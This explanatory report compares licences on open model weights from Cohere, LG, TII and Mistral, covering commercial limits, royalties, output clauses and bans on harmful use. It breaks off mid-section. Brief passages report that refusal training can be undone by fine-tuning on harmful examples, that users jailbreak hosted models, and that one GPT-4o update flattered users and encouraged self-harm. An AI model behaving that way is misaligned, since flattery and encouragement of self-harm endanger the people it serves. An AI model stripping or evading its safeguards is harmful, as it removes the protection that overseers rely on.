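# Non-commercial and custom licences as partial controls on open model weights

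## What a licence on open weights is meant to control

Open weights are the trained parameters of an AI model, published by its developer so that others can download, run and modify the model on their own machines. Most developers attach a licence. Some licences allow almost anything, while others exclude businesses, limit the size of the companies that may use the model for free, or forbid uses such as fraud and harassment. A custom licence is one that a developer writes or alters for its own models, rather than a standard one that many unrelated projects share. A restrictive licence is at best a partial control, because once someone has the file, the developer depends on the law and on that person's willingness to comply.

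### What a download gives away

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, with a much smaller amount of code to run them. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful responses, and according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), they capture what the model has learned. Anyone who downloads them has a complete working copy of the model and can study it, change it, share it and run it on a home computer or a rented server without contacting the developer again. The training data and training code usually stay private, which is one reason the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) prefers the term "open-weight" to "open source" for most of these releases.

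With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's computers. Because every request goes through its servers, the provider can keep records, block certain requests, limit how many a customer sends, and suspend accounts. It can also change the model for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how open-weight models differ with two releases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models.

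Hugging Face can delete a model's page, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real obstacle for casual users, but copies on private disks and other websites remain. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

Safeguards also give little control over open weights. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, so a user who runs the model at home can leave them out. A model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests is part of the weights, but it is easy to remove. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. They consider it more durable to filter hazardous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. However, developers must do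 this before release, and even then a user can supply the missing information in a prompt.

The contrast between hosted models and open weights has exceptions. Users also jailbreak hosted models, and customers have removed safety training through fine-tuning services that some providers sell. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a company that hosts the weights. That company can monitor its customers and suspend their access at its own discretion, but the original developer still can't.

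### Permission and promise

The developer keeps a legal claim, and its reach depends on what kind of claim it is. A licence, in the strict sense, is permission to do something that the law would otherwise reserve to an owner. *The GPL Is a License, not a Contract* (Jones, 2003) quotes the lawyer Eben Moglen, who compares a licence to a dinner invitation. The guest is not trespassing, because the host gave permission, and owes nothing in return. A contract is an exchange of obligations. In Jones's example, a pond's owner lets someone fish there in return for half the catch. Each side has promised something, and the owner can sue for the fish.

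Copyright and contract claims require the owner to prove different things. An owner who relies on copyright need only show that someone copied or distributed the work without permission. A defendant who answers that the licence gave permission has to show that he obeyed its conditions. An owner who relies on contract has to show that this defendant agreed to the terms.

The American case *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* shows why that matters. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling over 3,000 telephone directories into a database. It sold the discs to the public for about $150, under a licence that limited them to non-commercial use, and charged businesses more. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version, ignored the licence and sold the listings over the internet for less than ProCD's commercial price. The court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings, but it enforced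 the licence as an ordinary contract because the software had displayed the terms on his screen and would not run until he accepted them. But Judge Easterbrook (1996) also wrote that copyright is "a right against the world", whereas contracts generally affect only their parties, so someone who found a copy of the disc on the street would owe ProCD nothing under the licence.

People often redistribute model weights. Suppose a student accepts a developer's terms on a download page and later posts the file elsewhere, and a stranger downloads it from there without seeing any terms. If copyright covers the weights, the stranger needs the owner's permission to copy them, which is available only under the developer's conditions. If copyright does not cover them, the developer may have a good claim against the student but none against the stranger. Many licences try to address this with a pass-on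 clause, which requires anyone who redistributes the model to impose the same restrictions on the next recipient, but the clause is only as strong as the agreement that contains it. Whether anyone can own weights is unsettled, as Klyman (2024) notes in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*.

In practice one document can be both a licence and a contract, so titling it a licence does little to settle whether it is also a contract. Easterbrook treated ProCD's "license" as a contract and did not address the legal difference between the two. A reader commenting on Jones's article objected that a programmer who follows a free-software licence and publishes improvements has given something of value in return, which looks much like a contract.

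### From permissive to research-only

Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT are at the least restrictive end of the range. They allow commercial use and require little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices. Mistral released Mixtral-8x7B and xAI released Grok-1 under Apache 2.0, and Microsoft released Phi-2 under MIT.

A size limit is somewhat more restrictive. Some licences set a revenue threshold, above which a company loses the free licence or takes on extra duties. Others base the limit on the number of users. According to Klyman, Alibaba Cloud restricted firms with more than 100 million users from using its Qwen-VL model. Small businesses are unaffected, but the few companies large enough to compete with the developer, or to pay it well, have to negotiate.

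A non-commercial clause excludes business use at any scale, though licences define "commercial" differently. Research-only terms are narrower because they also exclude personal use, such as a hobbyist planning family holidays with a model.

Custom licences add further conditions at any point along this range. In *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley warns companies to expect volume limits, branding requirements and bans on using a model or its outputs to train a competing one. A licence anywhere on the range can also include a behavioural-use clause, which forbids certain uses because they are harmful. The research coalition BigScience released its BLOOM model with a list of such prohibitions, while Meta released MusicGen-Large under a standard Creative Commons licence that bars commercial use but has no such list.

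Any of these restrictions puts a model outside "open source" as defined by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that approves open-source licences. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists the OSI's criteria and the reasons for them. Point 5 rules out discrimination against persons or groups. Point 6 rules out limits on any field of endeavour, and gives business and genetic research as examples. Points 7 and 10 are less well known but also matter for weights. Point 7 requires that everyone who receives a copy has the same rights without signing an additional licence, and point 10 bars a licence from depending on a click of acceptance. A gated download, in which the user must log in or accept terms before receiving the file, is hard to reconcile with either point. The OSI's later definition for AI applies the same freedom to weights, which people must be able to use "for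 any purpose" and without asking permission.

Objections to restricting use are partly practical. When Meta described its Llama 2 model as open source, the Open Source Initiative objected, in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, that nobody can know beforehand which uses will turn out well. The Linux kernel came to be used in medical devices and aeroplanes because no licence had restricted it to other purposes. Even requiring users to obey the law causes trouble, since laws differ between countries and some are unjust. The Initiative acknowledges in its answers to common questions that freedom for everyone includes freedom for evil people. The GNU Project, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, goes further and compares software to a pen. It argues that a pen's maker should have no power over what people write with it, even if someone writes an order for torture.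 On this view, the way for developers to influence how a program is used is to decide what it can do.

These arguments are about which freedoms software users should have, not whether restrictions work. A developer who cares more about preventing misuse than about the label "open source" has little reason to be persuaded by them.

### Protecting sales and preventing harm

Restrictions on weights have two aims that are easy to confuse because the same licence often serves both. Meta's Llama 2 licence, for example, limited commercial use by some companies and, in a separate policy, banned certain activities for everyone.

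ProCD's licence is a clear example of the commercial aim. It let the company charge businesses more than households even though, as Easterbrook observed, customers in a shop do not wear tags saying which they are. Mistral gave much the same reason in May 2024, when it released its coding model Codestral under a new Non-Production License. Mistral AI (2024) explained that other firms were building profitable products on its models in a way that "sometimes fails to contribute to our success, research, and independence". The announcement mentions fairness and growth but not misuse.

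The second aim appears in acceptable use policies, which list forbidden uses and bind the user when a licence or terms of service incorporate them. Klyman collected such policies from 30 developers and found 127 distinct prohibitions. The motives are mixed here too. More than 40 of the prohibitions concern content that may be illegal, which Klyman attributes partly to developers' wish to reduce their liability. Sixteen of the developers also forbade customers to build a competing service, a restriction that can protect sales.

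Limiting commercial use and preventing harm are different aims. A bakery that uses a model licensed for non-commercial use to answer customers' orders breaks the licence but harms nobody. A man who uses the same model to harass a former partner may comply with a non-commercial clause, because he earns nothing from it. Someone who sells fake intimate images made with the model breaches the non-commercial clause and probably any behavioural-use clause as well. A non-commercial clause therefore prohibits some harmful uses, but only because they are also commercial.

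Four developers outside the United States and China have combined these terms in different ways. Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses, has published weights for non-commercial use. LG AI Research, part of the South Korean LG group, wrote its own licence for its EXAONE models. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in the United Arab Emirates attached a separate acceptable use policy to its Falcon 180B model. Mistral AI, in France, has released some models under Apache 2.0 and others under more restrictive licences.

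### Six tests

Whether terms like these control anything depends on the answers to six questions. ProCD's licence illustrates each one, though its task was easier than that of a licence on weights.

- Does the term cover the harmful use? ProCD's did, since selling the listings was plainly commercial. For weights, the harm and the wording often fail to match.
- Does it bind the user? Zeidenberg had accepted the terms on his own screen. A person with a second-hand copy of a model may never have seen any.
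- Can anyone find a breach? Zeidenberg advertised his on the internet. A model running on a private machine sends no signal to its developer.
- Does anyone act on it? ProCD sued, because a rival was undercutting its prices. A developer may have much less reason to pursue a stranger who harms somebody else.
- Does it change behaviour? Zeidenberg read the licence and went ahead. The reverse also happens: Klyman expects companies to comply with terms that nobody enforces, because they are wary of legal risk, so a licence can fail the two previous tests and still have some effect.
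- Does it last? Zeidenberg bought three editions of the database and found the same licence in each. An AI developer can release its next model on looser terms, and users who dislike the old restrictions can then switch to the new model.

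## Who may use the models: the commercial limits compared

Cohere, LG, TII and Mistral have all limited business use of some of their models, but in different ways. Under Cohere's licence, whether a use is allowed depends on its main purpose. LG's EXAONE licences allow research and, in the newer version, teaching. TII's Falcon licence of May 2023 charged successful businesses a royalty, while Mistral's "modified MIT" licence allows free use by smaller companies but excludes large ones. A start-up may therefore be able to build a product on one of these models for free but have to negotiate a contract to use another.

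The table gives the commercial terms only. Most of these licences also forbid harmful uses.

| Licence | Free use | What needs permission or payment | Commercial limits on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, Creative Commons non-commercial licence with addendum | Uses not mainly aimed at commercial advantage or payment | Any other use | No synthetic data for commercial purposes |
| LG, EXAONE 1.1-NC | Research | Any other use | Research only; no developing or improving other models |
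| LG, EXAONE 1.2-NC | Research and education | Any other use | No commercial use; no developing or improving competing models |
| LG, K-EXAONE 2.0 (Apache 2.0) | Any | Nothing | None |
| TII, Falcon licence of May 2023 | Uses that bring in no direct revenue | Permission for other uses, and by default 10% of attributable revenue above $1 million a year | Models trained on outputs count as derivatives |
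| TII, Falcon 180B | Any except hosting | Hosting | None |
| TII, Falcon 2, Falcon Mamba and the licence of December 2024 | Any | Nothing | None |
| Mistral, Non-Production License | Testing, research, personal use and evaluation, outside production | Any other use | None in the usage clause |
| Mistral, Research License | Non-commercial research | Any other use | Research only |
| Mistral, modified MIT (Devstral 2) | Any, up to $20 million in monthly company revenue | All use by larger companies | None |

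### Purpose and setting

Creative Commons publishes standard copyright licences that let authors share their work on set conditions. Cohere's licence adds an addendum to one of these, Attribution-NonCommercial 4.0. It permits people to copy, share and adapt a model only for "NonCommercial" purposes, meaning those "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation".

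This definition classifies the use rather than the user, so a company's published study of the model's mistakes in Welsh is non-commercial, while a charity's sale of chatbot subscriptions is commercial. The word "primarily" also allows a little income, so a volunteer who runs a free study guide with one advertisement to cover the electricity bill is probably within the terms. A company that gives away an app to attract customers for something else is harder to judge. The only case the definition expressly settles is file swapping, which is non-commercial if nobody pays.

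LG takes the opposite approach and lists what users may do. LG Management Development Institute's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.2* allows use "solely for research and educational purposes", which include evaluation, testing, teaching and non-commercial competitions. Any other use needs LG's written agreement, so a hobbyist who plans a holiday with the model is outside the licence even though he earns nothing. The earlier *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.1* covered only research, so a teacher who demonstrated the model to a class had no clear permission.

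Both versions forbid commercial use in broad terms. Licensees may not develop or deploy products, services or applications that generate revenue, "whether directly or indirectly". The terms do not include the word "primarily", so a small or incidental gain could be enough to break them. A team may enter an EXAONE model in a competition only if neither the organiser nor anyone else receives a commercial licence to it. But a licensee can be a corporation, and LG does not confine research to universities, so a company's engineers may study an EXAONE model, at least until their study turns into product development.

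None of this applies to LG's largest model. LG AI Research released the 750-billion-parameter K-EXAONE 2.0 on 31 July 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, "allowing commercial use without restrictions". Its 236-billion-parameter predecessor had a different licence, so users have to check the terms for each LG model.

Mistral has written two licences that keep businesses out, and they differ more than their names suggest. The Non-Production License, which came with Codestral, restricts use according to where the model runs. Its central clause lets users run the model only for "testing, research, Personal, or evaluation purposes in Non-Production Environments". "Production" normally means the live system that people rely on, rather than a test copy. The clause also bars anyone from supplying the model in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The programmer Simon Willison quotes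 the clause in *Codestral* and calls the licence "extremely restrictive". In *License*, mrfakename asked on Hugging Face whether Mistral planned to switch to Apache terms, and the reply quoted the same clause and advised people to "stay away from these models".

Mistral AI described the Codestral licence as one for non-commercial purposes and research, but the clause has no general ban on commercial motives. A company can apparently try out Codestral before deciding whether to pay for it, even though its motive is commercial.

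Mistral AI's Research License allows use only for personal, scientific or academic research that is non-profit, non-commercial and not directly or indirectly connected with business operations. As examples of prohibited use, it lists company employees or contractors using the model for their "daily tasks", or for any test or proof of concept meant to generate revenue. Read literally, this excludes a company scientist whose daily task is basic research, although LG's licence would allow her use.

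### Royalties and revenue thresholds

TII's licence of May 2023 admitted businesses but charged them. It covered six models, the largest with 40 billion parameters. TII (2023) defined commercial use as use that brings in revenue "directly attributable" to the model, or, for a new use, that gives a reasonable expectation of such revenue. Anyone who planned this had to apply for permission, and TII would set a royalty rate in its reply. If the reply named no rate, the following formula applied, provided that the revenue was above $1 million:

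royalty = 10% × (attributable revenue in the past 12 months − $1 million)

A start-up that earns $2 million a month, all of it from an app built on Falcon, makes $24 million a year. It would owe TII 10% of the $23 million above the $1 million threshold, or $2.3 million. If only half its revenue came from the app, it would owe 10% of $11 million, or $1.1 million. A business that earns $900,000 a year from Falcon would owe nothing, but it would still need permission and have to report its revenue to TII in writing every year.

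TII used a narrower test to decide who needed permission than to decide how much they owed. A use was commercial only if it earned revenue "directly attributable" to the model, but the royalty applied to revenue attributable to the model "directly or indirectly". For example, a telephone company that ran a paid support line on Falcon would expect to pay a share of the line's fees, but TII could argue that good support also helps to sell telephones and ask for a share of those sales too.

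An insurer that used Falcon to sort its internal documents would need no permission, even if it saved millions in staff time, because it would earn no revenue directly from the model.

Commercial permission also let users share a modified Falcon on their own terms and keep their data private. Without it, they had to keep the modified model under TII's licence and provide the "source" version, which TII defined to include the datasets behind any fine-tuning. For a company with valuable customer data, this exemption may have mattered as much as the right to charge.

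TII's later licences require no such royalty. Falcon 2 11B (May 2024), Falcon Mamba 7B (August 2024) and models under the general licence of December 2024 are "royalty free and without charge". TII released Falcon 3 that same month. The general licence names no model and covers any model whose copyright notice refers to it (TII, 2024).

Mistral's revenue threshold depends on a company's total revenue, not on what it earns from the model. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which accompanies the coding model Devstral 2, begins like the standard MIT licence, but the rights it grants no longer apply if the "global consolidated monthly revenue" of the user's company or employer exceeded $20 million in the preceding month (equivalent to $240 million a year). A larger firm can ask Mistral for a commercial licence, which Mistral may refuse, or pay to use the model on Mistral's servers. It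 can also use the smaller, 24-billion-parameter Devstral Small 2, which is available under Apache 2.0, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral launches powerful Devstral 2 coding model including open source*.

Because the threshold depends on the preceding month's revenue, a company can repeatedly lose and regain its rights. A toy retailer that takes in $12 million in most months and $50 million in December would have no licence in January and regain it in February. The text has no grace period. It is also unclear about how the threshold applies to corporate groups. Consolidated revenue normally includes a company's subsidiaries but not its parent, so a small subsidiary of a multinational could try to claim that it qualifies. TII's licences avoid this by treating all companies under common control as one user.

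Mistral gave the same name to the licence on Mistral Medium 3.5, a newer general model that replaced Devstral 2 in the company's own coding tool. Press accounts of that licence conflict. AI Productivity's *Mistral Medium 3.5 Launches with Open Weights but No Commercial Use* reported that it prohibits anything connected with a business, even a freelancer's automation. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning and code into one* reported that it allows commercial use except by companies with high revenue. Mistral AI's Hugging Face page for the model, *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, supports The Decoder's account, permitting "both commercial and non-commercial use with exceptions for companies with large revenue".

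Mistral gives no figure for "large" on that page, though the $20 million in the Devstral 2 licence is a reasonable guess. It also calls the licence "open-source" there, which seems to conflict with the Open Source Initiative's rule against discriminating between groups of users.

### Selling access to the model

Hosting companies usually sell access to a model through an API, which lets customers' programs send requests and receive answers. If the model's developer also sells access, the host competes directly with the developer without having paid for the training.

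TII's September 2023 licence for Falcon 180B lets anyone build a commercial product on the model without paying, but it restricts hosting. A company that wants to offer "shared instances or managed services", through an API for running or fine-tuning the model, must apply to TII for a separate licence. TII exempts applications and "integrated end user products" that use the model in the background. A company may therefore sell a legal research website that runs on Falcon 180B, but it needs TII's permission to sell access to the model itself.

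Some services fall in between. For example, a company might sell online shops a customer-service system that their websites reach through an API. The company adds its own instructions, product data and checks, so it is selling more than the model, but its customers still receive a managed service through an API.

TII's licence for Falcon 180B also contains a drafting error. It requires people who redistribute the model to pass on the hosting restrictions "as set out in Section 8", but Section 8 is about trademarks and the hosting terms are in Section 9. A court might well overlook the error, but someone who received the model from a redistributor and wanted to host it could still argue that the restrictions had not been passed on.

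The other licences mostly treat hosting as another kind of commercial use. LG requires a commercial licence for it, and at least one company, FriendliAI, seems to have obtained one. A copy of LG's model card, Hugging Face's *EXAONE 4.0 32B*, directs users to FriendliAI for hosting and describes the company as licensed for commercial purposes. Mistral's Research License prohibits commercial entities from offering any hosted service, even a free one. Cohere's licence has no separate hosting term. A university that ran a Cohere model for other universities at cost would probably meet the licence's definition of non-commercial use, while a cloud company charging for access would not.

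Devstral 2's licence is almost the reverse of Falcon 180B's. A small host may sell access to Devstral 2 and undercut Mistral, but a large cloud company needs an agreement with Mistral. The chip maker NVIDIA offers Medium 3.5 on a trial service, and NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b* lists the modified MIT licence as the terms for using the model. Given its size, NVIDIA presumably has such an agreement.

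A firm that earns $25 million a month may not download Devstral 2 under the free licence, but it might be able to use the model through a small host. It would send requests to the host without obtaining a copy of the weights, so it seems to exercise none of the licensed rights. Mistral recommends its own hosted service to such firms but does not expressly stop them from buying elsewhere.

### Outputs and rival models

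A company can train a new model on an existing model's answers, a technique called distillation, and so reproduce some of that model's abilities without reusing its weights. A licence that limits only the weights would not prevent this.

LG's 1.1 licence is the strictest on this point. Users may not use the model, its derivatives or its outputs "to develop or improve other models", and LG owns every output. The ban may conflict with another term in the same licence, which lets researchers modify EXAONE, because a modified version could count as another model. Version 1.2 removes much of this difficulty by banning only the development or improvement of models that "compete with the Licensor's models". LG also gives up any claim to own outputs, although it still forbids their commercial use. LG does not define "compete", but a general chatbot for Korean offices surely would compete, while a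 small program that sorts hospital letters by department probably would not.

These terms make it harder for researchers to share their data. *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* (2026) released its data and documentation under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use, except for outputs derived from EXAONE, which remain under LG's 1.1 research terms. This meant assigning licences file by file, and anyone who wants to use the collection in a product has to separate the files by licence.

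The standard Creative Commons licence gives Cohere less control over outputs, because it covers copies and adaptations of the licensed work, and a model's answer is probably neither a copy nor an adaptation of its weights. Cohere partly fills this gap with its acceptable use policy, which the addendum makes part of the licence. The policy forbids "generating synthetic data outputs for commercial purposes", including to train, improve or benchmark derivatives of Cohere's models.

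Synthetic data usually means material that a model generates for training or testing other systems. The policy does not define the term, and a wide reading could also cover a shop's generated product descriptions. The policy also leaves "commercial purposes" undefined and omits the main licence's word "primarily". If a university laboratory generates practice questions for its own research and also passes them to an industrial sponsor, the main licence might allow this because research is the main purpose, but the policy might forbid it.

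TII preferred to charge for such projects. Its 2023 licence counted a model trained on Falcon's outputs as a derivative of Falcon, so a business that sold one needed permission and owed a royalty on the same basis. TII dropped this definition from its later licences. Mistral's Research License confines derivatives and outputs to research, even though Mistral claims no ownership of outputs. The modified MIT text applies the revenue threshold to derivatives, whoever made them, but has no term on outputs. A company above the threshold may not run someone else's fine-tuned Devstral 2, but it may use text that the model generated.

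LG and TII also require credit for derivatives. Anyone who modifies an EXAONE model must put "EXAONE" at the beginning of the new name. TII requires any publicity about a derivative to state prominently that it was built with TII's technology, even where the licence is royalty-free. This is a small burden for a researcher, but a company selling a fine-tuned Falcon under its own brand may mind more.

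### Five users

Suppose five users are interested in each of these models. A university laboratory wants to study the model and publish its findings. An employee of a small software company wants to test a prototype of a product the company hopes to sell. A start-up earns $2 million a month from an app built on the model. A firm that earns $25 million a month wants to use the model only to search its own documents. A hosting company with revenue below $20 million a month wants to sell access to the model through an API.

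| Licence | University laboratory | Employee's prototype | Start-up, $2 million a month | Firm, $25 million a month | Hosting company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Yes | Probably not | No | Probably not | No |
| LG, EXAONE 1.1-NC and 1.2-NC | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No |
| LG, K-EXAONE 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TII, May 2023 | Yes | Needs permission if revenue is likely | With permission, for $2.3 million a year | Yes, for internal use | With permission and a royalty |
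| TII, Falcon 180B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs a separate licence |
| TII, Falcon 2 and later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral, Non-Production | Yes | Yes, outside production | No | No | No |
| Mistral, Research | Yes, if unconnected with business | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral, modified MIT (Devstral 2) | Unclear for a large university | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The licences differ most on the employee's prototype. Nobody pays for a prototype, but its purpose is a later sale, so under Cohere's definition it looks like a use directed towards commercial advantage. LG's licence allows "evaluation" and "testing" but forbids "developing" products that generate revenue. She could probably compare EXAONE with other models on a set of sample questions, but once she starts building features for customers, she is developing a product. Timing also matters under the 2023 Falcon licence,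 which requires permission for a prototype only when somebody can reasonably expect revenue from it. Start-ups often expect revenue from products that never earn any.

Of Mistral's two older licences, the Non-Production License lets her test, while the Research License explicitly excludes her case. The modified MIT licence allows her to go ahead only because her employer is small. If she worked for a large bank, she could not use Devstral 2 even for a hobby at home, because the text refers to the employer's revenue and has no exception for private use. Mistral may not have intended this.

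The same wording causes trouble for the laboratory. A university with an income of $1 billion a year takes in more than $80 million a month from fees, grants and other sources. A university is not usually called a company, but it employs its researchers, and the licence has no exception for research. Whether a grant counts as "revenue" is also debatable. Mistral's description of the Medium 3.5 licence, with its exceptions for "companies with large revenue", suggests that it had businesses in mind, but a cautious university would want that confirmed. A student without a job there would not have this problem. Oddly, the Mistral licence most favourable to start-ups is the only one in the nine rows that leaves ordinary academic research in doubt because of the university's size.

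Under the 2023 Falcon licence, the start-up owes $2.3 million a year, while the firm with more than twelve times its monthly revenue owes nothing, because searching documents brings in no direct revenue. Devstral 2's licence instead lets the start-up use the model for free and bars the larger firm from using it for any purpose.

### What speaks for each line

Cohere's purpose test comes closest to the ordinary idea of non-commercial use. It permits a company's public-interest research and excludes a university's side business. But it leaves many cases in doubt. A company lawyer who can't tell whether a prototype is permitted will often advise against it, so careful firms will often do less than the licence allows. Less careful users can interpret "primarily" in their own favour. Mistral's Research License removes much of the uncertainty by naming the disputed cases, but it prevents a company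 from trying a model on its own work before negotiating. The Non-Production License, which allows testing, seems the better choice for a developer that wants to sell licences.

A royalty lets businesses start for free and pay when they succeed. But TII's rate applied to revenue, not profit, so a company that keeps 8 cents of profit from each dollar of sales would lose 2 cents on every dollar above the threshold if it owed 10%. TII could set a lower rate case by case, but the company then had to negotiate before it knew its costs. TII also relied on users to report honestly how much of their revenue came from Falcon.

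Mistral's revenue threshold is far easier to apply. Most companies know whether they earn more than $20 million a month, many large ones publish accounts, and small firms have no royalty to calculate. It also excludes the companies that can best afford to pay. The threshold does very little to prevent harm, because a fraudster using a home computer would earn well below the limit.

Requiring permission to host the model is the most promising commercial term as a safeguard, because a developer that approves hosts one at a time could require each of them to monitor its customers and suspend those who misuse the model. TII's public terms for Falcon 180B require hosts to apply and enter into a separate agreement, but do not require them to monitor or suspend customers. People who run the model on their own machines do not have to apply.

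## What may not be done with the models: clauses against harm

Commercial limits do not prevent many harmful uses, so some developers, including Cohere, LG and TII, add behavioural-use clauses to the licences for some of their models. Mistral forbids a long list of uses on the services it runs itself, but the list does not apply to its open weights.

### The Responsible AI Licence

The idea of using a model's licence to forbid harmful uses goes back to a proposal that first appeared in 2020. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) argued that people who publish AI models should write rules of conduct into the licence. Several of these researchers belonged to the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) Initiative, which gave such licences their name.

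Contractor and colleagues began their case by noting that journals and conferences expected researchers to publish their code and models, but that a published model can be used in ways its makers never intended, such as for mass surveillance or faked videos. Companies had issued ethical guidelines that nobody could enforce, and legislation was slow. A developer could hold the model back, as OpenAI at first did with GPT-2, but that prevented good uses as well. A licence was less drastic, and developers could use one at once because it relied on existing law. Contractor and colleagues also expected, as Klyman later did, that companies would comply out of legal caution.

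Some of the proposal's sample clauses restated general principles, such as a ban on imitating a person's voice or likeness to damage their reputation. Others were based on a particular model's known weaknesses. The licence for a weather model trained on data from the north-eastern United States would ban forecasting anywhere else, and the licence for a photo-captioning program that does badly in poor light would ban using it to describe scenes to people with impaired sight. Cohere, LG and TII have adopted only general clauses, which would read the same for any language model, whatever its weaknesses.

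One objection to such clauses is that they give developers a power they may use poorly. Klyman points out that developers alone decide which uses are acceptable. Captions that are sometimes wrong may still be better than none, but the sample clause takes that choice away from the person who can't see the photograph. Contractor and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They admit that anyone who rejects the terms loses the benefit of the model, and they suggest letting the people who supply training data vote on the clauses. They also concede that a licence nobody enforces can be as ineffective as an ethics statement.

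### What each developer forbids

Cohere has the most detailed list of the four for open weights. It expects users to obey local and international law, and its policy prohibits five kinds of harm: violence, harassment, sexual exploitation, misuse of sensitive information, and fraud and deception. The section on fraud names spam, phishing, false reviews and deepfakes. It also covers "misrepresenting generated content from models as human-created", so a student who hands in a generated essay as her own may breach it. The section on sensitive information includes inference, so a linguist who uses the model to guess the ages of anonymous writers needs legal authority or the writers' consent.

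LG instead relies on two broad clauses in the EXAONE 1.2 licence, published by LG Management Development Institute. The "unlawful use" clause forbids illegal, fraudulent or unauthorised activities and the creation of malicious or deceptive content. The "ethical use" clause forbids false or misleading information, discriminatory or abusive content, infringement of other people's rights, and any use that causes harm, "whether physical, mental, emotional, or financial", to individuals, organisations or communities.

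The shortest text is TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), which accompanies Falcon 3. It forbids four things:

- breaking any applicable law
- exploiting or harming "minors and/or living beings in any way", or attempting to
- generating or spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others
- defaming, disparaging or otherwise harassing others.

In Klyman's earlier comparison of 30 developers, TII's policy for Falcon 180B contained six distinct prohibitions, the fewest of all. Anthropic's had 69.

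Mistral AI's Research License has no list of harmful uses and does not require users to obey the law. Apart from the research limit, its only rule of conduct is that users must not pass off their modified models as official Mistral products. The usage clause of the Non-Production License does not mention harm either. The next clause, quoted in a reply to nib12345 in *Can I use the model's output code to develop software*, requires a separate licence for any purpose the agreement does not expressly authorise. The modified MIT licence for Devstral 2 lets people use the model "without restriction", apart from the revenue threshold and the requirement to keep the notices.

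Mistral does have a list of forbidden uses, but only for its own platform. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) forbids phishing, financial scams and weapons development, among other things. It excludes models that run on a customer's or partner's machines, as well as Mistral's "open-source AI models". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, marks this exclusion as unique among 352 platforms in its entry *Scope Exclusion for Non-Platform Deployments*. The exclusion fits the policy's stated principle that technology should be "as neutral as possible". It also fits Mistral AI's documentation page *Model weights*, which says the models "are not tuned for safety" so that users can work out their own moderation.

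ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Use Categories*, however, quotes a Mistral model card (the page that describes a model and its intended uses) as prohibiting the use of Medium 3.5 for malicious code and weapons development. It concludes that the usage policy applies this ban to downloaded copies. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the policy's own exclusion. Klyman also notes that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences seldom refer to them.

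TII also has stricter rules for its Falcon mobile app, a service that it runs. The app's terms, in force since November 2025, forbid content that promotes terrorism or self-harm, impersonation, and attempts to bypass safety systems. The Falcon 3 policy mentions none of these. But developers in general don't clearly write longer lists of prohibitions where they can suspend an account. Klyman found slightly more prohibitions among developers of open models, 24.5 on average against 20 for the others, and suggested that a ban is less of a burden to a developer that can't enforce it. The gap is small compared with the variation within each group, and his figure for Mistral, 38, came from terms for its hosted services.

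### Three uses as a test

Suppose one person uses a model to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. Another asks a model for help making a biological weapon. A third builds an agent, a program in which the model chooses and carries out a series of actions, and leaves it running unsupervised for weeks.

| Text | Phishing campaign | Help with a biological weapon | Unsupervised agent |
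|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Forbidden by name | Not named; "violence" may apply, otherwise the duty to obey the law | Not named; some of its acts may be forbidden |
| LG, EXAONE 1.2-NC | "Fraudulent" activities; "financial" harm | "Illegal" activities; "physical" harm | Not named; duty to take "reasonable measures" against misuse |
| TII, December 2024 | Ban on illegality; probably "verifiably false information" | Harming "living beings"; ban on illegality | Not named |
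| Mistral, Research License | Not named, but not research | Not named; the research limit may not exclude it | Not named; allowed for research |
| Mistral, Non-Production License, usage clause | Not named, but a live campaign is outside the permitted settings | Not named; the limits on purpose may not exclude it | Not named; allowed in tests |
| Mistral, modified MIT; Apache 2.0 | No term | No term | No term |

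Phishing is the easiest case. Cohere names it, and LG's word "fraudulent" plainly covers it. Under TII's policy, a message that falsely claims to come from a bank is verifiably false information. The sender might argue that he wanted money and did not intend to harm anyone, but that would not help him much, because the policy also forbids illegal uses and phishing is a crime in most places. The Research License does not mention fraud, but it excludes a real phishing campaign because stealing passwords is not non-commercial research. It would allow a university to send its own staff fake phishing emails as a study, while Cohere's policy has no exception for such a study.

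None of the texts for open weights names weapons, which is common. Klyman found that only seven of the 30 developers did so. Mistral was one of them, because of its hosted services. Cohere's ban on "engaging in, promoting, or inciting violence" clearly covers an attack, but it may not cover someone who is still gathering information. If it doesn't, only the duty to obey the law remains, and the law may not forbid the early questions either. TII's short policy is better worded here. It depends on the user's purpose and includes attempts, so it applies before anyone comes to harm. LG's clause forbids use that "causes" harm, which suggests that the harm must come first, but it also requires reasonable measures against misuse that "could result in harm or injury".

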